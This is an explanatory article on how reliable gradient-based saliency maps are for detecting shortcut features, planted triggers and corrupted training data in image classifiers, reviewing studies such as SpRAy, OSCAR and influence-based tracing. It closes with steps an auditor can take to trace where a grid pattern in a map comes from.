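The gradient also doesn't depend on where the brightness scale starts. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same output for every image, one with pixels from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels from −1 to 0. Their gradients are identical. Gradient times input differs because a black pixel is 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other. If the derivative for that pixel is 3, its attribution changes from 0 to −3. Integrated Gradients has the same problem with a baseline of zeros, but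 not with a baseline that is black in both encodings.

The gradient describes the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input, which limits its use in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues varied single pixels in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by up to 10% of their range. They used the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME to predict whether the output would rise or fall and whether it would respond strongly. On these images, all three methods were also close to random guessing. The gradient did better on some tables of numerical data, where the networks may have learned simpler functions. Rapid fluctuations like those that cause speckle would produce this pattern.

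Newer methods still need checking, since the rankings in Nishankar and colleagues' 2026 benchmark varied widely between networks. Better maps also don't necessarily help people. Shah and colleagues cite a randomised controlled trial by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which explanations did not improve participants' accuracy on a classification task.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a precise question and testing it by running the network on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than the pixel does, their formula implies that five random tests give a 92% chance of detecting a response of 0.01 within a 5% change of one pixel. For a watermark of ten pixels that may act only in combination, the number of tests needed rises to roughly 20,000, because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each pixel.

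## Can a saliency map reveal a shortcut feature?

A saliency map can reveal a shortcut if the image contains the shortcut and the viewer realises that the marked region is irrelevant to the task. Researchers have found real shortcuts this way. In controlled tests, though, maps helped much less when people didn't know what to look for. The maps could also suggest a shortcut in a network that had not learned one.

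### The tag behind "horse"

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions this case alongside a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was reacting to unrelated signals.

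A bright corner in a single map is easy to dismiss as a border artefact, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also looked for patterns that recur across many maps, using a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). As Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, SpRAy computes maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks them and clusters similar ones, and a person then inspects the clusters.

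Suppose 200 of 1,000 horse photographs have a tag in the lower left corner. Their saliency maps share a bright spot there, so these maps can form a cluster even though the horses stand in different places. A border line caused by padding would appear in all 1,000 maps, so it would not separate them into groups.

SpRAy users don't have to name a shortcut in advance, but the dataset must contain images with the shortcut, the maps must highlight it, and someone must recognize what the images in a cluster have in common. Neither of these discoveries relied on the plain input gradient, and the wolf example came from LIME.

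### Planting shortcuts on purpose

We can't tell from success stories how many shortcuts the maps missed. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts so that they knew which ones were present. They imagined a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, and an engineer who receives it without knowing about the tag.

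They used X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they added one of three shortcuts to the training images of a single class:

- a small text tag reading "MGH", like a hospital's label
- a distinctive pattern of paired vertical stripes
- a blurred background

They trained a small six-layer network and a ResNet-50, with five random seeds for each condition. To check that a network really relied on a shortcut, they defined the spurious score. If $\tilde x$ is the image $x$ with the shortcut added, $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the shortcut's class, the score is

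$$\Pr\big[\hat y(\tilde x) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big].$$

For example, if a network assigns 160 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 144 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85. They called a network normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. Their results therefore concern networks that rely on a shortcut very strongly or hardly at all.

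Measuring the spurious score doesn't require a saliency map. Anyone who already suspects the tag can paste it onto other images and see whether the predictions change, which is more direct than looking for it in a map. A map would be most useful when nobody has thought of the tag, since this test is then impossible.

### How similar were the maps?

Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index to compare maps. The index is 1 for identical images, and they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

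The measure for known shortcuts scores how similar the shortcut network's map of a tagged image is to an ideal map that marks only the tag. For unknown shortcuts, the cause-for-concern measure scores how similar the maps of a shortcut network and a normal one are on untagged images. A high value is bad because an engineer would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on tagged images, and a variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map. High values are bad for both, because the normal network doesn't rely on the tag.

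| Maps compared (tag shortcut) | Gradient, hands | Gradient, knees | Gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images vs the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Shortcut vs normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Shortcut vs normal network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Normal network on tagged images vs the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.81 |

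SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored close to the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation marked the known tag best, but its maps of untagged images also differed least between the two kinds of network. This fits its poor results in the randomisation tests.

The blurred background was much harder to find. The gradient's similarity to the ideal map was only 0.21 for hands, 0.13 for knees and 0.29 for dogs. Blur removes detail without adding an object, so even a correct map would give the viewer little to recognise.

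### False alarms from normal networks

The bottom row of the table is the most troubling for anyone hoping to diagnose a shortcut from a saliency map. On dog photographs, the gradients of normal networks scored 0.76 for matching the tag, while those of networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor using this measure would suspect the wrong network. On images of hands and knees, the networks that relied on the tag did score higher, but only by 0.09.

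Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution methods highlight the tag even when the network doesn't rely on it. This is plausible because a tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, and a network can be sensitive to such edges without using them to choose a class.

However, the similarity index may exaggerate the problem. The ideal map is black except for the tag, and the index counts two black areas as identical. If the areas near the tag make up 5% of the image, an entirely black map scores about 0.95 without marking the tag. Adebayo and colleagues describe their hand maps as quite faint, so some of the similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps. They calibrated the index on pairs of noise images and pairs of natural images, which scored below 0.005, but neither kind of image is mostly black.

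The same problem affects the result for blur. The ideal map for blur is bright over the whole background, so a faint map scores badly. Part of the drop from 0.65 for the tag to 0.21 for blur on hand X-rays may therefore reflect the size of the marked region. Comparing the share of total attribution that falls on the shortcut in each network would be fairer.

### Stripes

Of the three planted shortcuts, the stripes most resemble a grid artefact. Adebayo and colleagues report much the same findings for stripes as for the tag. The methods marked the stripes in images that contained them but also produced false alarms, and they gave no clear sign of the shortcut in images without stripes.

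The separate figures for stripes cover only the hand X-rays. They appear to compare the shortcut network's maps with the stripes alone, and are 0.78 for the gradient and 0.89 for guided backpropagation. The paper doesn't define this measure, so the figures should be treated with caution. For blur, the gradient scores 0.70 on this measure but 0.21 on the one the paper defines.

Stripes in a saliency map of a striped image have at least three possible explanations. The network may rely on the image's stripes, it may only be sensitive to their edges, or its strides may produce lines unrelated to them. Adebayo and colleagues knew where they had put the stripes in their images, and did not test whether a viewer could tell them from a grid artefact.

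They also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a possible concept. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Stripes are harder to cut out than a tag because they run across other things in the picture instead of forming a compact object.

### Why a map without the shortcut can look normal

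Suppose that $x$ is a pixel with real evidence about a child's age, and $z$ is a pixel in the corner that is 0 in ordinary X-rays and 1 where the tag is. A normal network computes $S = 2x$ for "pre-puberty", while a shortcut network computes

$$S = 2x + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5).$$

| | Normal network's gradient | Shortcut network's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No tag ($z=0$) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Tag ($z=1$) | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |

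On an untagged X-ray the two maps are identical, although adding the tag would raise the shortcut network's score by 5. This is because the tag detector is inactive, and a tiny change to $z$ won't activate it. A real detector has to recognise a whole arrangement of letters, so brightening one pixel of a blank corner will often have little effect.

An untagged corner doesn't always stay dark in the gradient map. If the network instead computed $S = 2x + 5z$, its gradient would be (2, 5) with or without the tag. Shah and colleagues found this kind of leakage in their digit images. Gradient times input would still leave an untagged corner dark.

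For the planted tag, the gradients of the two kinds of network were only weakly similar on untagged images, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42. The shortcut may not explain this difference, because Woerl and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a map greatly. Comparing normal networks with each other would show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut, but Adebayo and colleagues report no such comparison. In any case, their engineer would not have a normal network to compare with.

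The map must also be computed for the right class. A tag that raises the score for "pre-puberty" may not appear in the map for "late puberty". Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to explain images that contain the suspected shortcut, and to compute the map for the class it predicts. Practitioners can follow this advice only if they already suspect the shortcut.

### What 200 people concluded

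They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew in advance that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal.

Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a SmoothGrad map, a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV. TCAV tests how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

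| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Shortcut, not warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the shortcut classifier. With a warning, only TCAV did, with a median of 2. TCAV can test only the concepts that someone gives it, so it too depends on prior knowledge.

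SmoothGrad did slightly better than this summary suggests. Participants who saw its maps rated the shortcut classifier one point below the normal one, whether or not they had a warning. Without a warning, their ratings of the shortcut classifier also differed significantly from those of people who saw only predictions. The maps may have made them more cautious, but a median rating of 3 on a five-point scale would not be low enough to stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

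### Finding a planted trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues gave attribution methods an easier task in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted triggers in ImageNet classifiers, for example a smiley face that made the network classify an image as a bullfrog. They tested only whether a map of an image containing the trigger would highlight it. Each trigger was a 64-by-64-pixel patch at a random position in a 224-by-224-pixel image, with blurred edges so that the network couldn't learn to look for a sharp border.

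They ran 16 attribution tools from the Captum software library on a ResNet50 and a VGG19, with 100 images each. They measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's true position and compared the result with that of a plain edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The input gradient, LIME and three other tools beat it modestly on average. The other gradient-based tools, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did not.

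The score is higher when a map fills the whole trigger evenly. A map that marks a tenth of the trigger's pixels and nothing else gets a correlation of only 0.30. If half the trigger's derivatives are 1, half are −1, and the rest of the map is 0, the correlation is 0, but taking absolute values raises it to 1. Captum's saliency function takes absolute values by default, which may be one reason the plain gradient did better than more elaborate methods. The poor scores therefore show that a viewer may struggle to pick out the trigger, but they don't prove that the gradient was weak there.

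Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also caution that occlusion has known difficulties with very small features, large features and sets of features.

### Comparing rankings across a whole dataset

More recent methods pool the maps of many images so that an audit doesn't rest on someone's impression of a few examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) introduces one of them, called OSCAR. An auditor who suspects that a network uses, say, a person's sex to diagnose a disease needs three networks:

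- the one under audit
- a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex
- an attribute network trained to predict sex itself

OSCAR divides each map into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test images. It then measures how far the audited network and the attribute network agree beyond what both share with the baseline. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the correlations between the rankings of the audited network $T$, the attribute network $A$ and the baseline $B$, this partial correlation is

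$$\rho = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are both 0.8 and $r_{TA}$ is 0.64, then $\rho$ is 0, because the baseline accounts for all the agreement between T and A. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.9 instead, $\rho$ is 0.72. The correction should also remove much of the effect of a border line that all three networks share.

OSCAR was tested on networks trained on data with strong built-in biases. One task was to recognise blond hair in portraits. The training data held 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for ResNet50 and 0.85 to 0.86 for InceptionV3. It was 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays with a similar bias by sex, and 0.89 on brain scans.

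As they balanced the training data, the correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the portraits, which is good evidence that the correlation tracks reliance on the attribute. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict gender from the portrait network's hidden features almost equally well whether the training data were biased or balanced, since a network can contain information that doesn't drive its decisions.

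The regions also helped repair the portrait ResNet50. Weakening its features in shortcut regions and strengthening those in task regions raised its worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while using shuffled maps instead left it at about 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same treatment raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3% and slightly lowered InceptionV3's.

These results come from Grad-CAM maps, which are too coarse to show a fine grid. Averaging over regions also hides fine detail. If faint stripes evenly covered every image of one class, they could raise the attribution of all regions equally and leave the ranking unchanged. OSCAR could therefore miss a fine periodic shortcut.

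### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A single ranking for a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that occurs in only some images. Achara and colleagues therefore apply the same three-network comparison to each image and look for recurring patterns, usually eight per dataset. In one group of portraits, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images. Of those ten, nine showed men and eight showed blond hair, which is consistent with a training set that had few blond men.

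They also used the groups to predict where a network would fail. They measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained well over 20% of the errors on all five datasets. The ranking can save an auditor time, though it requires correct labels for the first half.

Masking experiments give weaker support for calling the marked regions shortcuts. If a network relies on a region to predict the attribute, hiding that region should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. Achara and colleagues masked 32 of 256 cells in each image, using two kinds of map on ten dataset-network combinations. The gap narrowed in only 5 of the 20 comparisons. In one of these, a ResNet50 on chest X-rays, it narrowed by 5.9 percentage points, but masking random cells narrowed it by 5.7. Masking task regions usually did much more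 damage, so the maps seem to find evidence that the network depends on.

Masks create unnatural images, which makes this test hard to interpret. Changing features inside the network worked better. When the maps came from groups, suppressing shortcut regions while amplifying task regions narrowed the gap in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 points.

The way the method scores a region may also contribute to the weak masking results. The score is the product of two numbers, which measure how much more or less important the region is to the audited network and the attribute network than the baseline predicts. Values of 2 and 1.5 give 3, but so do −2 and −1.5, so a region that is less important than expected to both networks can also count as a shortcut region. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the maps as proof of what causes a decision.

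### Do these methods find unknown shortcuts?

OSCAR and its extension only partly answer the objection from 2022. The auditor has to name an attribute, have labels for it and train two more networks, but doesn't have to know what the attribute looks like in the image. This matters in medicine, where networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally can't point to. However, an auditor who doesn't think of the hospital as a possible shortcut still won't test for it. Achara and colleagues suggest using other tools to propose candidate attributes and then testing these one at a time.

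SpRAy comes closest to a search that doesn't require specifying the shortcut in advance. Delzer and Bender tested it with very little data and extremely strong shortcuts. Several methods for repairing a network require labels showing which training images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

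Clustering saliency maps can miss a shortcut that appears in nearly every image of a class, because the images without the shortcut are the ones that expose it. If 990 of 1,000 horse photographs carry a tag in the corner, relying on the corner looks like the model's normal way of recognising a horse, and the ten exceptions may be too few to form a cluster. Clustering can also miss a shortcut such as object size or background colour, which has no fixed place in the image, so its maps may not resemble each other.

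Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the repair method that worked most consistently in their tests, doesn't need these labels. It looks for a small change to an image that would flip the network's decision. If adding a tag to a photograph of a cow changes the network's output from "cow" to "horse", the altered picture shows the shortcut, even though the original had no tag for a saliency map to mark.

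## Can a pattern in the map diagnose corrupted training data?

A grid in a saliency map is almost no evidence that the training data are corrupted, because strides and patches also produce grids in the maps of networks trained on clean data. Some other changes in a map carry information about the data, but an auditor can judge them only by knowing how often they appear when the data are clean.

### What seeing a pattern is worth

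In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 networks were trained on corrupted data and the other 900 on clean data. If grids appear in the maps of 95% of each group, 950 networks have a grid, and 95 of them were trained on corrupted data. That is 10%, the same share as among all 1,000 networks, so seeing a grid in this example does not help diagnose corrupted data.

Now take a pattern that appears in 80% of the corrupted networks and 5% of the clean ones. That makes 80 corrupted and 45 clean networks, and Bayes' theorem gives the probability of damaged data $D$ as

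$$P(D \mid \text{pattern}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.10}{0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = 0.64.$$

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 16, not on how striking the pattern looks. The probability of corruption also depends on how common corrupted data is. If only 1% of networks had corrupted data, the same pattern would raise that probability to just 14%.

A grid is probably about as likely to appear when the training data is clean as when it is corrupted. Muzellec and colleagues found almost as much fine detail in the gradient of an untrained network as in that of a trained one, and an untrained network has no training data that could be corrupted.

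### Planted backgrounds and flipped labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately corrupted training data and tested whether saliency maps could reveal the corruption. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, then trained another after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The second network assigned 97% of sky and bamboo pictures without animals to the matching class, so it had learned the backgrounds.

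Its maps also marked the backgrounds. The plain gradient had a structural similarity of 0.62 to an ideal map in which the whole background is bright and the animal is black. It scored 0.83 against a softer ideal, weighted by the network's own map of the empty background. These scores need some caution, since VarGrad scored 0.075 against the first ideal and 0.98 against the second. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the index with random noise, which scored practically zero, but the scores include no comparison with a network trained on ordinary backgrounds, so they don't show how often such a network's maps would look the same.

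Wrong labels were much harder to see in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with its correct label and one from a network trained with a wrong label. The structural similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried.

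For the plain gradient, the reason may be that Adebayo and colleagues drew absolute values, which hide changes of sign, so 0.3 and −0.3 are equally bright. If a bird-or-dog network has a single output, evidence for "dog" is evidence against "bird", and swapping the two labels mainly reverses the sign of the derivatives. Some methods' maps also changed mainly in sign in the label randomisation test.

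Even when a network was trained on an entirely different dataset, this can be hard to see in its gradient maps. When a network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on clothing were both given pictures of clothing, their gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.70. The two networks' rankings of the pixels were unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.001, but a person can't see these rankings by looking at the maps.

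Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated each classifier on the same scale from 1 to 5 as in the 2022 shortcut study. These are the median ratings:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
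| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the mislabelled classifier, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the classifier with planted backgrounds. A majority said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it. The maps made people somewhat more suspicious here than in the 2022 study.

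### A class full of the wrong objects

A more extreme labelling mistake is to fill a whole class with the wrong objects. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) trained one ResNet18 to detect buses and trains, and a second on data in which every picture labelled "bus or train" showed a car, van or truck. People with machine-learning experience studied 32 examples of the two networks' predictions and then judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images.

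| Maps shown | With the examples only | With the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial map designed to give the answer away | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of the differences from 67.8% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect slight improvements. The most striking difference, the drop to 48.9%, narrowly missed their significance threshold (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). If the effect is real, SmoothGrad maps misled people who could see them while answering.

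This might happen because the faulty network is a car detector, so its map of a street scene may well highlight a car, which looks sensible for a network that is supposed to recognise vehicles. The mistake is in the class label, which the map doesn't show. Participants could instead notice it from the predictions, because one network repeatedly classified cars as buses. Only 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM mentioned this, compared with 41.7% of those with the artificial maps.

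### An audit of 24 abnormal networks

People might miss differences that a computer could measure. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, therefore replaced the human viewer with a distance $d$ between pictures that was designed to match human judgements of similarity. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds and compared 24 abnormal ones with them. If $z$ is the suspect network's map of an image and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the normal networks' maps of it, the anomaly score is

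$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}.$$

The score is the average distance from the suspect map to the normal ones, divided by the average distance between normal maps. For example, distances of 0.36 and 0.30 give a score of 1.2. Dividing accounts for how much retraining alone changes a map. It should also discount any grid that comes from the architecture, because all the networks have the same strides.

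A method detected a network if the network's average anomaly score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's. In the localisation test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the network behaves abnormally, such as images with a planted trigger. The localisation score is the probability that a random image from the second group has a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Each cell below gives the number of networks detected, followed by the localisation scores.

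| Change to the training data | Networks | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number printed in the corner | 4 | 4; 42–85% | 2; 69–80% | 1; 53–55% |
| Planted trigger | 6 | 1; 94–99% | 4; 100% | 3; 95–99% |
| One class missing | 3 | 0; 46–61% | 0; 43–69% | 0; 58–81% |
| Faces blurred | 1 | 0; 85% | 0; 87% | 0; 76% |

All the methods easily detected networks trained on very noisy or restyled images, but those networks had much lower accuracy, so a routine accuracy test would also have detected them.

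Detection is difficult because the auditor needs images that contain the hospital tag or the trigger. The triggers are the clearest example. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six networks from ordinary photographs, but its maps were clearly abnormal almost every time the images contained the trigger.

The results give a rough idea of the ratio in the invented example. A thirteenth normal network would beat the other twelve by chance about once in 13, so the false-alarm rate is about 8%. Integrated Gradients found all four networks with printed class numbers, a ratio of about 13, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 59%. For triggers it found one in six, a ratio of about 2, which would raise the same suspicion only to 19%. With so few networks, these figures are very uncertain.

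The results also depend on the distance measure. Guided backpropagation detected one, four or five of the six networks with triggers, depending on which of three networks supplied the distance. Integrated Gradients kept its perfect result on printed class numbers with all three.

Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, and consider the failures more informative than the successes. For example, their auditor has twelve healthy copies of the network for comparison. They didn't test the plain input gradient, which could have a higher or lower detection rate than the methods they did test.

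### When the data really do contain a grid

Inferring corrupted training data from a grid in the saliency map would be most plausible if the images themselves contained a regular pattern. JPEG compression can create one, because it processes an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them. In datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images, the natural pictures are often JPEG files while the generated ones are stored without loss, so compression predicts the label.

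Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, showed that detectors exploit this. They trained ResNet50 detectors on GenImage, a large dataset with this imbalance. Compressing generated images made the detectors call many more of them natural, but compression could also have destroyed the traces of the generator. They therefore took uncompressed photographs of real faces, which contain no such traces, and compressed those. This is how often a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney recognised them as natural:

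| Uncompressed | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Quality 80 | Quality 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 100% |

The photographs in every column are real, so the detector must be responding to the compression. When Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors on natural and generated images compressed at the same quality, average accuracy on test images of quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%.

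This is a documented case of a periodic pattern in the data that affects a network's decisions, but the evidence comes from altering images, not from gradient maps. It doesn't follow that an 8-pixel grid would appear in such a map. The detector may respond to the loss of fine detail that compression causes rather than to the block edges. It also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels first, which changes the spacing of those edges. In a photograph 450 pixels wide, about the usual size in GenImage, they end up roughly 4 pixels apart. Two stride-2 layers can produce the same period with clean data. In photographs of other sizes the edges have a different spacing, so averaging maps over many images would blur any grid.

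A network can also rely on regular patterns in undamaged photographs. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of spatial frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They removed one frequency at a time from all the images of a class, measured how much the network's loss increased, and kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased it most.

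A ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised 80% of zebras from these frequencies. When Wang and colleagues filtered pictures of other classes in the same way, the network classified 11.8% of them as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. For container ships, it recognised 54% of the ships and classified 18.9% of the other pictures as ships. It also confidently classified a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra.

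These photographs are uncorrupted, and the stripes in them are a real feature of zebras. If a map of a zebra showed regular stripes because the network relied on them, the pattern would come from the data, but it would be wrong to infer that the data were corrupted. Wang and colleagues identified the shortcuts from changes in the loss, so their results don't show what an input-gradient map of such a network looks like.

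### Tracing a prediction back to the training images

In October 2025, Bacha and George showed that a map of a test image can miss a defect in the training data. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep, but not cows, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the two apart. The network then often mistook sheep without a red square for cows.

For one misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, although the missing square caused the mistake. Bacha and George then used the similarity of loss gradients described earlier to find the training images that most influenced this prediction. These were sheep with red squares, and a map of the pixels responsible for such an image's influence highlighted the square.

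In a follow-up experiment, they trained 17 networks on pictures of dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, putting a coloured patch on a different proportion of the dog pictures for each network, from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the networks misclassified more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the brightest pixels in the influence maps fell inside the patch. The networks could still recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one, so ordinary test accuracy would have given little warning.

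Bacha and George also tested whether the maps mark the right pixels in undamaged images. They kept only the top 20% of a training image's pixels according to the map, trained the network on the masked image for one step, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is weaker evidence because it shows only one sheep image and doesn't include the plain input gradient. The digit experiments of Shah and colleagues showed that a gradient can be bright where a feature is missing, so the input gradient might have marked the empty corner.

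Influence can also help to find wrong labels. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled images, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training images by self-influence, an estimate of how strongly an image affects the network's loss on that same image. A mislabelled image tends to rank high because the rest of the data contradicts its label. To reach each mislabelled image, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set, compared with an expected 50% in random order. They caution that the method needs much more testing.

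Bacha and George criticised influence functions, a related technique, for returning the same kinds of unusual training examples, such as outliers and mislabelled images, for many different test images. Such examples explain a particular prediction poorly, but they may be useful to someone searching for corrupted data.

### Looking at the data instead

All these influence methods require the training images, and anyone who has the images can inspect them directly. Scrolling through the sheep photographs would reveal the red squares within seconds, but Bacha and George did not compare their method with manual inspection. Counting the images in each class would reveal a missing class, which none of the methods in Denain and Steinhardt's main test detected.

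Compression is even easier to check. *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a September 2026 study of detectors, describes a collection of real and generated faces in which all the real images had one JPEG setting and all the generated ones had another. A program could separate the two classes from the file headers alone.

A random sample of images is often enough to reveal wrong labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, 50 randomly chosen images will include at least one error 99.5% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, the chance falls to about 40%, and it takes around 300 images to reach 95%. Ranking images by self-influence is more useful for such rare errors, because the inspector can start with the highest-ranked images. Inspectors can't see some other defects by eye, such as mild compression or a trigger of a few altered pixels.

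Finding a defect in the data does not show that the network uses it. One detector in *Fusion Under Component Failure* separated real from generated faces almost perfectly, scoring 0.9961 out of 1, but the study could not determine how much of that came from compression. Compressing all the files the same way can partly answer this question. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a detector that seemed, implausibly, to improve when its test images were heavily compressed. Re-encoding all the images at the same quality beforehand cut the apparent gain from 0.022 to 0.011. Most of the remaining gain came from one generator, whose small images had been enlarged.

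## How can one find out what caused a pattern?

An auditor can run six tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The first five examine where a pattern in the map comes from. Only the sixth tests whether the network relies on the pattern, by changing it in the images and measuring the effect on predictions.

Suppose a classifier has five stride-2 layers, for a total stride of 32, and its gradient maps contain lines 8 pixels apart. Its training images are 256-by-256-pixel JPEG photographs, and its input is always the central 224 by 224 pixels. The crop starts at pixel 16, a multiple of 8, so the edges of JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks fall in the same places in every input. Three stride-2 layers also produce a period of 8 pixels. The grid could therefore come from the strides alone, or the classifier could have learned to use block edges, either wherever they occur or only at those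 fixed places.

### Look at the raw values

The auditor should save the derivatives before taking absolute values, capping or resizing, and then enlarge a small area by copying pixels. If the grid is missing from the saved derivatives, the display created it.

Resizing a saliency map for display can easily create a pattern. Suppose the raw map is a checkerboard with a period of 2, and a viewer shrinks it from 224 to 196 pixels by skipping every eighth pixel. The pixels on either side of each skipped pixel have equal values, so a seam appears every 8 pixels of the original map. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that smoother filters such as bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos also create false patterns when software doesn't widen them to match the amount of shrinking, a fault in several common libraries.

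The same fault can affect the photographs before they reach the network, so a grid in the raw values may still come from resizing the images rather than the map.

### Measure the period

In a 224-pixel map, lines 8 pixels apart produce a peak at 28 cycles per image in the Fourier transform, and sharp lines add peaks at 56, 84 and 112. The auditor should average the strength of the spectrum over a few hundred maps, keeping the horizontal and vertical directions separate. Speckle strengthens the spectrum across a broad range of frequencies but produces no narrow peak.

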